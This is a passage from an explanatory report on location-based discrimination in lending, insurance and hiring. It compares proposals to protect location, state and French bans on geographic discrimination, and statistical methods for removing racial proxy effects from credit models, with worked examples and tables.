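The weaker version of the proposal concerns recourse, the changes an applicant could make to turn a refusal into an approval. Saxena and colleagues cite work by Ustun and colleagues (2019) on giving rejected applicants steps they can take. Those steps have to be achievable. For example, a model might score people with doctorates worse than others with the same salary, but an applicant cannot undo a doctorate. Saxena and colleagues would treat a low-income applicant's home address the same way, because poor families often cannot move.

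In mathematical terms, finding recourse means searching for the cheapest set of changes that brings an applicant's score up to the threshold:

minimize cost(a), subject to score(x + a) ≥ threshold

Here x is the applicant's current data and a is the set of changes to it. If location is immutable, a cannot include a new address.

Suppose a lender requires 40 points and calculates the score like this:

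score = income in thousands of dollars − 8 for a South address − debt / 500

A South applicant with an income of $44,000 and debts of $1,000 scores 44 − 8 − 2 = 34, and the lender refuses. If the lender's software could recommend any change, it could suggest moving to North, which would raise the score to 42. It can't suggest this if location is treated as immutable. Paying off the debt would raise the score only to 36, so to be approved, the applicant would have to earn $6,000 more, or clear the debt and earn $4,000 more.

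The refusal itself is unaffected. A North applicant with the same income and debt scores 42 and gets the loan, and the South applicant still needs $8,000 more income to reach the same score. Under the stronger version of the proposal, the lender would have to drop the 8-point penalty, and with the other weights unchanged the South applicant would also score 42 and be eligible. (In practice the lender would refit its model, and the other weights would shift.)

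Treating the address as immutable could leave the applicant worse informed. If the lender deletes "move" from its list of suggestions and does not mention the 8 points elsewhere, the applicant may conclude that income was the whole problem. A lender that adopts this version should disclose the effect of the address separately.

The idea becomes more demanding if someone uses it to test the model as well as the advice. A retired South applicant with a fixed pension of $44,000 has no route to approval, since clearing the debt is not enough and the pension will not rise. An auditor could count the applicants in each area who have no route to approval, and a regulator could require lenders to reduce that number, though Saxena and colleagues do not propose this.

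They also limit this protection to applicants of low socioeconomic status, so a lender would need an income threshold to apply it. The protection is in tension with their defense of sharp school district boundaries elsewhere in the paper. They argue there that a low-income family can make sacrifices to live in a better district, which assumes that at least some of these families can move.

### Race as a characteristic of places

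Other scholars and some courts have also connected race to place, mostly without discussing algorithms. In *Racial Territoriality* (*UCLA Law Review*, 2010), Elise Boddie observes that law treats race as a characteristic of individuals and argues that places can have a racial identity too, which comes from biases about the people who live in them or spend time there. Boddie uses the term "racial territoriality" for discrimination that keeps people of color out of public spaces that others regard as white. *Racially Territorial Policing in Black Neighborhoods* (Boddie, 2022) extends the theory to the way police treat Black areas, and anyone who lives in or visits them, as criminal.

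Applying Boddie's theory to credit takes a further step, but it helps explain the position of the A applicant in South, whom the lender refuses despite a default risk of 6 percent. That applicant has suffered because of the race of other people in the area. But the theory does not cover every disadvantaged place. A poor white county where borrowers often default has no such racial identity, so the theory gives no reason to protect its residents. The literal version of joint protection does cover them.

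The European Union's highest court has dealt with a similar problem. In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company installed the meters in one mainly Roma district about 6 meters above the ground, where customers could not read them. Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015) gives the usual height elsewhere as 1.7 meters. The company justified the height by saying that people in the district had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, which presents the complainant's side, the company placed every customer's meter in the district at this height, regardless of payment history.

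Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop there, complained of discrimination although she was not Roma. In July 2015, in the case known as CHEZ, the court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination applies whoever is affected, according to the Traveller Law Database's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v. Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia*. The white couple in *Laufman* had benefited from a similar principle.

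According to a press summary by the European Court of Justice (2015), the court also thought the practice seemed disproportionate to the company's aims of protecting the network and recording consumption, even if customers in the district had abused the meters. A creditworthy applicant in South has a similar complaint, since he or she is also disadvantaged by what other people in the district have done. But a proportionality test allows measures that treat a district differently for good reason and with less harm. CHEZ therefore supports protecting location where it is tied to ethnicity, but gives little support to a rule that location may never matter.

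A more recent European case concerns public housing in Denmark. Danish law requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in "transformation areas" by 2030, and some tenants lose their leases as a result. An area that is disadvantaged in respects such as unemployment, crime, education or income qualifies only if more than half of its residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" for five years.

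The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on December 18, 2025, but left the final decision to the Danish court that had asked for guidance. According to the EU court's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Danish court must assess direct discrimination by asking whether the criterion is really based on the ethnic origin of most residents, and whether residents are treated worse than people in comparable areas below the threshold. A higher risk of losing one's home can count as worse treatment. If the Danish court finds no direct discrimination, it must still consider whether the law puts certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the law is a proportionate way to promote social cohesion. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the EU court, had considered the scheme direct discrimination, according to training slides from ERA, a European law academy.

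Like the audit of matched areas, the comparison the EU court asked for holds social conditions constant and examines the effect of ethnic composition. It does not guarantee that residents will win. On November 23, 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court rejected a claim by tenants of Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør that was not part of the EU case. The tenants had received notice in 2020 under a plan to get the estate off the government's list. Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) reports that the judges found no direct discrimination and no basis in the case for finding indirect discrimination.

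None of these rulings binds an American court, but the Danish result is discouraging for supporters of joint protection because the Danish rule explicitly refers to where residents' families came from. A zip code in a credit model contains no such reference, so an applicant would have to prove the connection with statistics.

### Objections to the proposal

One of the three objections that Saxena and colleagues answer is that spatial inequality is a structural problem that governments should solve through policy, and that adjusting a mortgage model only distracts from the cause. They agree that better models cannot replace reform, but argue that automated decisions also change cities, and that limits on these systems can keep inequality from growing while reform is under way. This argument is persuasive for mortgages. If owners in South cannot borrow to repair or sell their houses, prices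 may fall and defaults rise, and the next model will rate South as even riskier. The argument is less persuasive for credit cards, because a single card issuer probably has little effect on a neighborhood.

Another objection is that existing methods for making algorithms fair are good enough. Proponents of protecting location reply that many of those methods assume independent observations, whereas people who live near each other tend to be alike, and that results can change when someone redraws the geographic boundaries. They are right that location needs its own statistical methods, but this does not show that it needs protection. A lender could use such location-specific methods to keep location in its model and remove the racial effect.

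Lenders are most likely to object to the cost. Critics warn that fairness constraints make systems less efficient, which could harm the people the constraints are meant to help. Saxena and colleagues concede that there is often a short-term trade-off. They expect long-term gains to offset it, because unfair systems risk new regulation and a loss of trust, and because a lender that explores neglected areas may find good customers there.

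The short-term cost to the lender can be large. Suppose that, in the example, a loan with a 7.5 percent risk of default breaks even, so one default costs the lender about as much as 12 repaid loans earn. If the lender ignored location and approved everyone, its total profit would fall by about 63 percent. It would still make money, but it might well tighten its cut-off, and a cut-off below 7 percent would mean no loans for anybody.

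The argument about exploration has some force here. South has 200 A applicants with a 6 percent risk, and B applicants from better-off families who are equally safe. The lender would profit from all of them if it could identify them, but it will not learn how while it refuses everyone in South, because it collects no repayment records there. However, a lender that seeks out customers in neglected areas is using location to make decisions, which the strict version of joint protection forbids. Saxena and colleagues recommend both exploration and joint protection in the same paper, so they would need an exception for this kind of lending.

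Nobody appears to have tested joint protection on lending data, so the size of its drawbacks in practice is unknown. The position paper contains no experiment, although it criticizes earlier researchers for rarely checking whether a correction for location reduces bias against protected groups. It asks others to measure that bias before and after the correction, and to report any loss of accuracy. The nearest application is in car insurance, where Jafta and colleagues used *B-Fair* on premiums collected by the news organization ProPublica and reached similar conclusions to ProPublica's. They measured disparities in existing prices. To learn what would happen if a lender adopted joint protection, researchers would need the race, address and repayment history of the same borrowers. Mortgage lenders are among the few companies that hold all three.

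## The case for banning location as a criterion

A plain ban on using location as a criterion would avoid most of the questions that joint protection leaves open. Lenders and landlords could not count an applicant's address or the area around a property against anyone. Applicants would not have to show that race contributed to a refusal, and nobody would have to decide which fields have a documented history of discrimination.

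A ban on using location is easy to understand and fairly easy to check. An examiner could submit the same application with a North address and then a South one, and see whether the decision changed. That test needs no racial data, whereas auditors checking a credit card issuer for racial disparities usually have to estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses.

A ban also protects people whom race discrimination law mostly leaves out. Suppose the lender refuses the group A applicant in South, whose default risk is 6 percent. That applicant can sue if the lender avoided South because of its residents' race, as the white couple in *Laufman* did. But if the lender cites only South's default rate, the applicant has no obvious claim, because the harm falls mainly on group B. Residents of a poor, mostly white county are in a similar position.

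A ban also does not depend on the disputed doctrine of disparate impact. *Illinois Prohibits Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Kully, 2026) describes a state law, signed on July 31, that covers discrimination "whether by purpose or effect," including in loans. An applicant in South who sued under it would still have to connect the lender's use of zip codes to race or another listed attribute, and the lender could then plead business necessity. A claim under a plain location ban would involve neither step.

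The main objection to a ban is that location helps predict risk. In the example, the default rate within each group is 2 percentage points higher in the South than in the North, and a strict ban would make the lender ignore this difference. A mortgage lender would also have to ignore how easily houses sell in the area. State legislatures have responded by adding exceptions, which largely determine what their bans can achieve.

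### State anti-redlining laws

Several states restricted the use of location in mortgage lending in the 1970s or soon after, and those restrictions are still law. Perhaps the plainest is the Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 120/3*, the central section of the state's Fairness in Lending Act, which bars a lender from denying a loan or varying its terms because the property "is located in a specific geographical area." A separate paragraph covers the borrower's race, gender, disability and national origin, so an applicant can complain about location without mentioning race.

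But under the next section, *815 ILCS 120/4*, lenders may still consider "sound underwriting practices." These include the borrower's willingness and financial ability to repay, the property's market value, and the diversification of the lender's investments.

The exception for market value is the one that most directly lets location still affect lending. Suppose two identical houses would sell for $300,000 in North and $200,000 in South, and a lender will lend up to 80 percent of the price. The owner in North can borrow $240,000 and the owner in South $160,000. The $80,000 difference comes entirely from location, and the lender has complied with the act. If houses in South are cheaper partly because white buyers avoid a Black neighborhood, race also affects the size of the loan.

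A lender could also use the diversification exception by arguing that it already has enough loans in South. The exception for ability to repay is harder to interpret. The lender might argue that a South address is itself evidence about ability to repay, since 9.2 percent of South applicants default. The act does not specify whether a lender may judge a borrower by the neighbors' defaults. If it may, the ban stops only lenders who avoid an area for no financial reason. The ban is much stronger if the lender has to look at the borrower's own income and debts.

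Washington's law gives a reason to prefer the stricter reading. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 30A.04.510*, passed in 1977 and still in the 2026 code, bans the use of location in almost the same words as the Illinois act, though only for loans on single-family homes. It separately forbids lending standards that "have no economic basis." If any economic reason justified using location, the ban on location would add almost nothing to that rule. Washington's underwriting exceptions, in *RCW 30A.04.515*, are nearly identical to those of Illinois. Washington lenders may also refuse a loan because of location where a law or regulation restricts building or living in the area.

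California's Housing Financial Discrimination Act of 1977 is stricter in two respects. The act, as printed in the *2009 California Health and Safety Code*, forbids lenders to base a decision even partly on "conditions, characteristics, or trends in the neighborhood." A lender therefore could not comply by replacing the zip code with the local crime rate, which the Illinois wording may permit. The exception is also narrower. The lender has to show that ignoring such conditions would be unsafe and unsound "in the particular case," so a general policy of caution about an area should not be enough.

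California's act also treats race and location differently. A lender may never consider a neighborhood's racial or ethnic composition, or any expected change in it, but may consider other local conditions if it can meet the test above. It may always consider the property's fair market value. In its findings in the California Code, the legislature condemns refusing loans because of neighborhood conditions "unrelated to the creditworthiness of the applicant" or to the value of the property. The main ban was still in the code in January 2025.

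*Geographic discrimination in making mortgage loans prohibited*, section 9-f of New York's Banking Law, protects only a "prudent loan," defined as one that is prudent by acceptable banking standards. A bank that considers lending in South imprudent could therefore argue that the ban does not apply. The property must also be in the area the bank ordinarily serves or in a community where it has an office. A bank that has never served South can therefore fall outside the ban, even though deciding not to serve an area can itself be a form of redlining. A rejected applicant can ask the state's superintendent of financial services to review the refusal.

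The Michigan Legislature's *Mortgage Lending Practices* (1977) is narrower than these bans, although it is often grouped with them. It restricts refusals based on a neighborhood's "racial or ethnic characteristics or trends" or on the age of its buildings, but it does not prohibit the use of location in general. It also exempts decisions made under written criteria that the lender applies uniformly to all neighborhoods in the metropolitan area. Lenders must consider market value and signs of recovery such as active community organizations and public investment.

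The Michigan act is unusual in defining a neighborhood, which is a census tract inside metropolitan areas and a zip code area elsewhere. The act also allows a lender to consider the physical condition of all structures within 750 feet, so a lender could count derelict buildings nearby against a sound house. An injured applicant can recover up to $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But the act forbids class actions, which makes it difficult to challenge a pattern of many small losses. A bill to amend the act went to a House committee in February 2026, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5497* (2026).

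A small change of wording can make a ban much weaker, even within one state. The mortgage licensing law in Illinois, *205 ILCS 635/3-8*, covers refusals based "solely" on the property's location, so a lender with any second reason may escape it. The Illinois Human Rights Act uses the Fairness in Lending Act's words about location but, in the 2025 text of *775 ILCS 5/4-102*, applies only where the lender acts "on the grounds of unlawful discrimination." The applicant therefore also has to show a connection to a protected attribute.

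All these lending laws concern the location of the property, so none of them would stop a credit card issuer from scoring applicants by zip code, or a landlord from rejecting people because of where they live now. They therefore restrict the use of location where lenders have the best reason to consider it, but not where the reason is weaker. New York has a rule about a customer's own address, *Geographic restrictions*, but it covers only deposit accounts. It bars a bank from having a general practice of refusing these accounts solely because of where the customer lives, if the customer lives in the same county as the branch.

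### Zip codes in Illinois hiring and car insurance

Illinois legislators have recently considered zip codes in two other fields. In employment, they passed HB 3773, which restricts the use of zip codes as proxies. The original version barred employers that used predictive data analytics from considering an applicant's zip code "when used as a proxy for race" to reject the applicant, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3773* (2023). The final version extended the rule from race to all the attributes that the employment law protects, according to LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024). It also prohibits employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent.

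The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* reports that the law left important questions about implementation unresolved, and that the state asked for comments on draft rules until June 29. Employers may apparently still prefer applicants who live near the workplace, as long as zip code is not a proxy for a protected attribute. To win a case, a rejected applicant would need evidence that it was a proxy. A plain ban on using location would remove that requirement.

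In car insurance, a plain ban has not yet become law. A February 2026 Senate bill, summarized by BillTrack50 (2026), would have stopped insurers from using a zip code "in any manner that increases an insured's premium." This wording leaves a possible loophole, since an insurer could charge everyone South's price, offer a discount in North, and argue that it had not increased anyone's premium. The bill was in committee in March. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1252* (2025) would have regulated the use of territory and required insurers to show that their practices had no disparate impact, but it went back to the House Rules Committee the same month.

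In early May, Axios' *Illinois bill targets how car insurance rates are set* (2026) described a third bill that would base prices on driving record rather than age, credit score or zip code. Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias campaigned for it, but a weaker bill passed later that month. Hancock's *Insurance regulation bills clear General Assembly* (2026) reported that this bill contained no ban on zip codes. Giannoulias nonetheless said it achieved his aims, because prices would have to reflect "actual risk."

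Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on August 4, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Hancock (2026) notes in *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes* that the law forbids "unfairly discriminatory" rates and allows the state to order refunds. Insurers objected even to this version and predicted higher costs and fewer choices. The new standard probably leaves most zip code pricing in place, because insurers will say it is fair to charge more in a zip code where accidents and thefts are more common.

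### France's ban on discrimination by residence

France has gone further than these states by making a person's own place of residence a prohibited ground of discrimination. *La reconnaissance publique des discriminations territoriales* (Kirszbaum, 2016) traces the campaign for this change. In May 2009 Gilles Poux, the mayor of La Courneuve, a suburb of Paris, complained of "territorial discrimination" to the Halde, then the national equality body. The Halde recommended adding this ground two years later, and parliament did so in an urban policy law of February 21, 2014.

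The French Parliament's *LOI n° 2008-496 du 27 mai 2008* (2008), as amended up to 2018, prohibits discrimination based on place of residence in employment, education, health care, and access to goods and services, which presumably include loans and tenancies. In civil cases, claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove an objective reason for the decision.

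The statute also prohibits indirect discrimination. A lender that ignored addresses would therefore still need to justify any other criterion that particularly disadvantaged people from certain areas. An examiner who only swapped North and South addresses would miss such a criterion.

For goods and services, however, a supplier may treat people differently because of where they live if it has a legitimate aim and its means are necessary and appropriate. The same statute denies this defense for differences based on origin, surname, ethnicity or supposed race. A French bank could argue that high default rates in an area justify stricter terms for its residents, but it could not make that argument about an ethnic group. This resembles the underwriting exceptions in the American laws, except that the bank would have to show its policy was necessary.

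France's penal code, which also lists residence as a prohibited ground of discrimination, has a narrower exception for people who would be in manifest danger when supplying a good or service. A courier might use it to refuse a delivery to a particular street, but a bank that takes applications online could hardly do so.

Another exception allows measures that favor residents of certain areas to promote equal treatment. With such an exception, a legislature can let lenders seek out customers in neglected neighborhoods, which a literal ban on using location would forbid, without letting them avoid those neighborhoods. California and Michigan make similar allowances for special loan programs.

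Few people seem to have used the new ground. The Défenseur des droits, the public ombudsman that replaced the Halde in 2011, reports in *Multiplication des critères de discrimination* (2018) that residence accounted for 3 percent of discrimination complaints in 2017, compared with 17.4 percent for origin and 22 percent for disability. Its head office received roughly 5,000 discrimination complaints a year, so about 150 would have concerned residence.

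Nobody appears to have published a count of court rulings on discrimination by residence. In a preface to the same volume, Sandrine Zientara-Logeay, who directed a legal research body attached to the Justice Ministry, wrote that discrimination cases of all kinds were rare and that claimants relied on very few of the more than 25 grounds. The low numbers suggest that making a law simple is not enough to get it enforced. They do not prove that discrimination by address is rare, since a rejected applicant seldom learns that the address was the reason.

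### Whether the French ground helps ethnic minorities

Kirszbaum calls the recognition of territorial discrimination *une avancée en trompe-l'œil*, an illusory advance, and argues that it mainly benefits white people in stigmatized neighborhoods. Part of the evidence comes from a national survey on discrimination, in which people cited where they lived far less often than skin color, origin or nationality. Members of the majority population reported clearly more discrimination if they lived in officially designated poor areas. Living in these areas made almost no difference for children of immigrants, and immigrants reported more discrimination when they lived elsewhere.

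Experiments with job applications support the same conclusion. Researchers sent employers fictitious applications that differed in name or address, and found that a bad address mainly hurt well-qualified candidates without an immigrant background. The best-known experiment, from 2011 and 2012, used only French candidates with French names, so it could detect a penalty for the address but could not show how that penalty affects minorities. Kirszbaum concludes that discrimination by name and discrimination by address are not cumulative, so an employer who rejects a candidate because of an Arab name will not change the decision when the law bars considering the address.

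This is a serious objection to a location ban wherever the decision-maker can see or guess a person's ethnicity. A landlord who meets applicants or reads their names can keep discriminating without using their addresses. The objection is much weaker for a lender with a blind model. In the North and South example, the lender has neither names nor race, and the 800 B applicants in South are refused only because of their zip code. A ban would remove the only information that separates them from applicants in North, though in a real model other proxies would remain. The French experiments also concern jobs, so they are less relevant to credit than paired tests of banks.

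Kirszbaum's other, political criticism is that residence gave French institutions a way to discuss discrimination without naming ethnicity. In February 2013 a government committee on urban policy promised to recognize territorial discrimination, but the words "ethnic," "racial" and "origin" never appeared in its section on discrimination. The Paris region's 72-page equality plan described discrimination by origin as the most common kind in France, but included only two paragraphs of practical measures against it. La Courneuve, whose mayor had started the campaign, had no declared policy against ethnic discrimination. SOS Racisme, an antiracist organization that welcomed the new ground as a historic victory, strongly opposed collecting ethnic statistics.

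Members of minorities could already claim indirect ethnic discrimination when an employer or landlord used their address against them. But such a claim requires a comparison between groups, and French institutions have long resisted the ethnic statistics needed to make it. Now that location is itself a prohibited ground, a person of Algerian descent whom a bank rejected because of an address in La Courneuve, for example, can complain without proving anything about ethnicity. Kirszbaum seems to underestimate this benefit.

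The documents show that institutions used the language of place to avoid the subject of race, but not that the residence ground caused this. By Kirszbaum's own account, French officials had avoided ethnic categories for decades, and the government had largely abandoned its earlier efforts against ethnic discrimination before 2014. The ground looks more like a result of that reluctance than its cause, though it may have made the reluctance easier to sustain.

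The danger is smaller in the United States, where race has been a protected attribute for decades and mortgage lenders record it. It would grow if a legislature offered a location ban as a replacement for race discrimination law, or stopped collecting racial data because enforcing the ban does not require it. Without that data, regulators could not tell whether the ban had reduced racial gaps.

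## The case for keeping location and removing its racial effect

A ban on location stops lenders from counting the 2 points of default risk that a South address adds for members of either group. Some economists and actuaries would keep those 2 points and remove only the 2.4 points that come from race. Others would let a lender use almost any input, including zip codes, as long as its model does not produce a wider racial gap than the business needs. Both approaches require data on race, which a ban does not. The two approaches differ in how they treat the racial gap that remains once zip codes no longer serve as a proxy for race.

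### Averaging race out of the score

To correct its model, a lender first trains it with race as an input, so that the model can attribute to race what it would otherwise attribute to the zip code. The lender then scores every applicant as if race were unknown:

score(x) = the sum, over all races r, of prediction(x, r) × share(r)

Here x is everything the lender knows about the applicant except race, prediction(x, r) is the trained model's estimate for someone with features x and race r, and share(r) is that race's share of all applicants. In the example, each group makes up half the applicants, so the formula gives the same scores as the narrow interpretation of joint protection: (4 × 0.5) + (8 × 0.5) = 6 percent in North and (6 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.5) = 8 percent in South.

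A blind model in effect does the same sum, but weights each race by its share among people with the same features instead of its overall share. In North, this gives (4 × 0.8) + (8 × 0.2) = 4.8 percent. Nobody has to program these weights, because North's repayment records already come from that mix of people. The correction replaces the local mix with the overall one, so an address no longer gives the model any information about race.

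The table compares the resulting scores with the true default rates.

| Applicants | True default rate | Blind model | Corrected model | Location banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, North | 4% | 4.8% | 6% | 7% |
| Group B, North | 8% | 4.8% | 6% | 7% |
| Group A, South | 6% | 9.2% | 8% | 7% |
| Group B, South | 10% | 9.2% | 8% | 7% |

The gap between the two groups' average scores falls from 2.64 points to 1.2. The remaining gap is the 2-point effect of location multiplied by the 60-percentage-point difference in the share of each group that lives in South. Whether the correction gets anyone in South a loan still depends on the cut-off, but if the lender charges riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them, the correction changes every price.

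The corrected score is 2 points too high for every A applicant and 2 points too low for every B applicant, wherever they live, because it ignores race and the groups' default rates differ. A applicants in North lose from the correction, since their score rises from 4.8 to 6 percent.

### From unemployment benefits to bail and insurance

Pope and Sydnor proposed this method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) for variables such as zip codes and credit scores, which are legal but contentious because they correlate with prohibited ones. They illustrated it with data from a system for profiling unemployed workers. They claim that the method removes proxy effects and predicts better than a rule that restricts the contentious variables outright.

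The example supports the claim about accuracy. The corrected scores differ from each zip code's actual default rate by 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 points under a ban.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the method to decisions about which defendants to release before trial. Pope and Sydnor had sorted inputs by whether society finds them acceptable. Yang and Dobbie object that many inputs that seem acceptable are also correlated with race, so they correct all of them. In their New York City data, every input they tested was correlated with race, including age, the current charge, past convictions and the average income of the county of arrest. This is a good reason to prefer correction to a ban on zip codes alone, because a model without zip codes can still use its other inputs as proxies for race.

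They used records of 264,379 Black and white men whom the city's courts released before trial between 2008 and 2013, and predicted who would fail to appear in court. They then simulated releasing the half with the lowest predicted risk:

| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Race used in the prediction | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Blind model | 69.5% | 8.38% |
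| Corrected model | 70.4% | 8.40% |

They estimate that using the corrected model across the city instead of the blind one would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period and led to 76 more missed court dates. The correction hardly reduced accuracy, but it also achieved much less than leaving race out of the prediction. At a release rate of 90 percent, it made almost no difference. These results may not carry over to lending by zip code, because the model's only information about place was county income.

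Yang and Dobbie also offer a variant in which the model is trained on white people only and applied to everyone. They suggest it for cases where the records of minorities are less reliable, for instance because police arrest them more readily. A similar problem could arise in lending if lenders gave group B worse terms, since those terms may have caused some of its defaults. In the example, training on group A alone gives scores of 4 percent in North and 6 percent in South. With a cut-off of 7.5 percent, the lender would approve all 2,000 applicants, expecting 100 defaults but getting 140. The variant is safer for a lender that makes a fixed number of loans, because then only the ranking of applicants determines who is approved.

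Actuaries derived the general form of the formula. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) distinguish three prices. The best-estimate price uses the protected attribute, the unawareness price comes from a model that omits it, and the discrimination-free price averages the best-estimate prices over the attribute's possible values. Yang and Dobbie insert the average value of race into a linear equation, which gives the same answer as averaging the predictions. The two methods can differ in a more complicated model, such as a neural network, where averaging the predictions avoids calculating a prediction for an applicant who is part one race and part another.

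The effect also appears in real insurance data. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes the same four researchers' study of a motor insurance portfolio. The study found that standard pricing models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

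### What the correction costs

A corrected model makes systematic errors about places. Suppose a loan breaks even at an 8.5 percent risk of default. The corrected lender accepts South's 1,000 borrowers because their score is 8 percent. It expects 80 defaults, but 92 borrowers default. The lender loses money in South, and its total profit is about 19 percent lower than if it lent only in North. A ban would lead to the same loans here, because it would give everyone a score of 7 percent. The correction protects the lender better than a ban only at cut-offs between 7 and 8 percent, where South stays excluded, or when the lender sets prices.

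The corrected scores can also be wrong on average. In the original example they average 7 percent, which is the true overall rate. But suppose B applicants in South defaulted at 14 percent instead of 10. The formula would then give 6 percent in North and 10 percent in South, an average of 8 percent, but the true overall rate would be 8.6 percent. An insurer that based its premiums on scores that were too low in this way would collect too little to pay its claims.

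*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats the overall shares as the natural weights but allows others, for example to remove such a bias. Weighting group B at 60 percent instead of 50 would raise the scores to 6.4 and 10.8 percent and restore the correct average. The weights must still be the same for every address, or location would again act as a proxy for race.

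Recent papers extend the method. Location correlates with national origin as well as race, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to handle several protected attributes at once. It also cites new work by Lindholm and colleagues that measures how much proxy discrimination a set of prices contains. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to cases where the insurer holds the protected attribute only in a privatized form. All these versions still require someone to have collected the attribute.

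### Whether the remaining effect belongs to the place

The correction removes differences between races, but it does not show that zip code affects default. Suppose location has no effect, and default depends only on race-linked wealth and whether an applicant has savings. In group A, savers default at 2 percent and others at 8 percent. In group B, the figures are 6 and 12 percent. In each group, two thirds of applicants in North have savings, compared with one third in South. This produces the default rates in the table above, so the corrected model would still add 2 points for a South address. It would rate an applicant with savings as riskier in South than in North because fewer applicants in South have savings.

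Yang and Dobbie accept this. They note that proxy effects arise mechanically whenever a model omits race, whether or not its weights represent causes, and they aim only to remove those effects. *A multi-task network approach* adds that the averaging has a causal justification if insurance claims follow a certain causal structure. A lender that wants to describe the remaining 2 points as the effect of the place would need evidence of such a structure.

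A deeper problem is that race may have helped make the place risky. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that equality law overlooks how race and its so-called proxies shape each other. If decades of redlining in South made borrowers of every race there more likely to default, the statistical correction would count all of that damage as an effect of location itself, because the damage falls on both groups alike.

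This is a strong argument against calling a corrected score free of the effects of past racial discrimination. It is a weaker argument about what a lender should do, since loans in South may really be riskier, whatever the cause. A regulator that wanted lenders to absorb the cost of past redlining would have to require it openly, because no averaging formula will make them do so.

### Judging a model by its results

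Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) against regulating what goes into a model, because attention to inputs alone misses discrimination in the model's outputs and in the way it works. The paper includes a simulation of mortgage pricing with various inputs excluded. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) explain that examining inputs suited older scoring systems, which had few of them. A modern model may combine so many inputs that nobody can trace how each one relates to repayment. An examiner learns little by confirming that such a model excludes zip code, because a combination of other inputs may reveal much the same information.

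On this view, an examiner should ask how the model's decisions differ between groups, and whether the lender could have reduced the difference without hurting its business. The second question already arises in the last step of a disparate impact claim, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives. To search for one, a lender trains many versions of its model, changing the inputs, the weights or the training objective. It records how well each version predicts and the gap in approval rates between groups. A version that predicts as well as the current model and has a smaller gap is a less discriminatory alternative.

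If the lender in the example could use only zip codes, it would find nothing, because each of its 1,000 loans that it moved from North to South would add to the expected defaults. But suppose that savings explain the location effect, as above, and that the lender starts asking about them. It could then lend to the 1,000 applicants with savings and expect 36 defaults instead of 48. It would approve 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, raising group B's approval rate from 25 percent of group A's to 67 percent. The search succeeds because the lender replaces the zip code with a better predictor of default, and correcting the weight on the zip code could not have achieved the same result.

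The drawback of searching is that the result depends on who does it and how hard they look. An outside plaintiff rarely has the lender's data, and a lender has little reason to look for evidence against its own model, especially since the 2026 change to Regulation B removed disparate impact liability for credit outside housing.

Actuaries have warned against going further and requiring equal outcomes. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which claims depend only on permitted features, so a price based on those features is free of proxy discrimination. Yet if one of the features is even slightly correlated with the protected attribute (0.1 in their example), average prices vary with that attribute. A rule requiring the same distribution of prices in every group would then force the insurer to charge everyone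 the same price. A competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could keep using the feature.

The price in their example also fails two other popular tests, which compare people with the same claims or people who pay the same price. *What is fair?* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, distinguishes proxy discrimination from demographic disparities in its title. Their warning applies fully to strict equality of outcomes, but less to a search for alternatives, in which the lender has to reduce disparities only where it can do so without giving up anything important.

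### A test on mortgage data

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, and FairPlay, a company specializing in algorithmic fairness, tested a technique that such searches can use. Merrill, Jones and colleagues, in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, trained models on about 3.2 million American mortgages from 2010 to 2016. The models predicted whether a borrower would fall 60 days behind on payments within four years. An ordinary model learns by reducing its prediction errors. The researchers added a penalty for differences between the groups' score distributions, so the model had to trade the two aims off against each other:

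total loss = prediction error + weight × difference between the groups' score distributions

The penalty covered Black, Hispanic and Native American borrowers, each compared with white borrowers, and women compared with men. The researchers tried 100 settings for each type of model and picked the fairest among the most accurate. They counted the riskiest sixth of borrowers as refused.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a loan that went bad as riskier than one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. They measured fairness as the ratio of approval rates between groups, as in the 80 percent rule.

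| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Approval ratio before | Approval ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, linear | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| National, neural network | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Los Angeles, neural network | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The national neural network moved from below the 80 percent threshold to above it with no visible loss of accuracy. Models that set interest rates also improved in three of four cases. In the national linear model, the standardized difference between groups, which is the gap relative to the overall spread of rates, fell by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. The study's summary table lists this reduction as 50 percent because it divides by the later figure.

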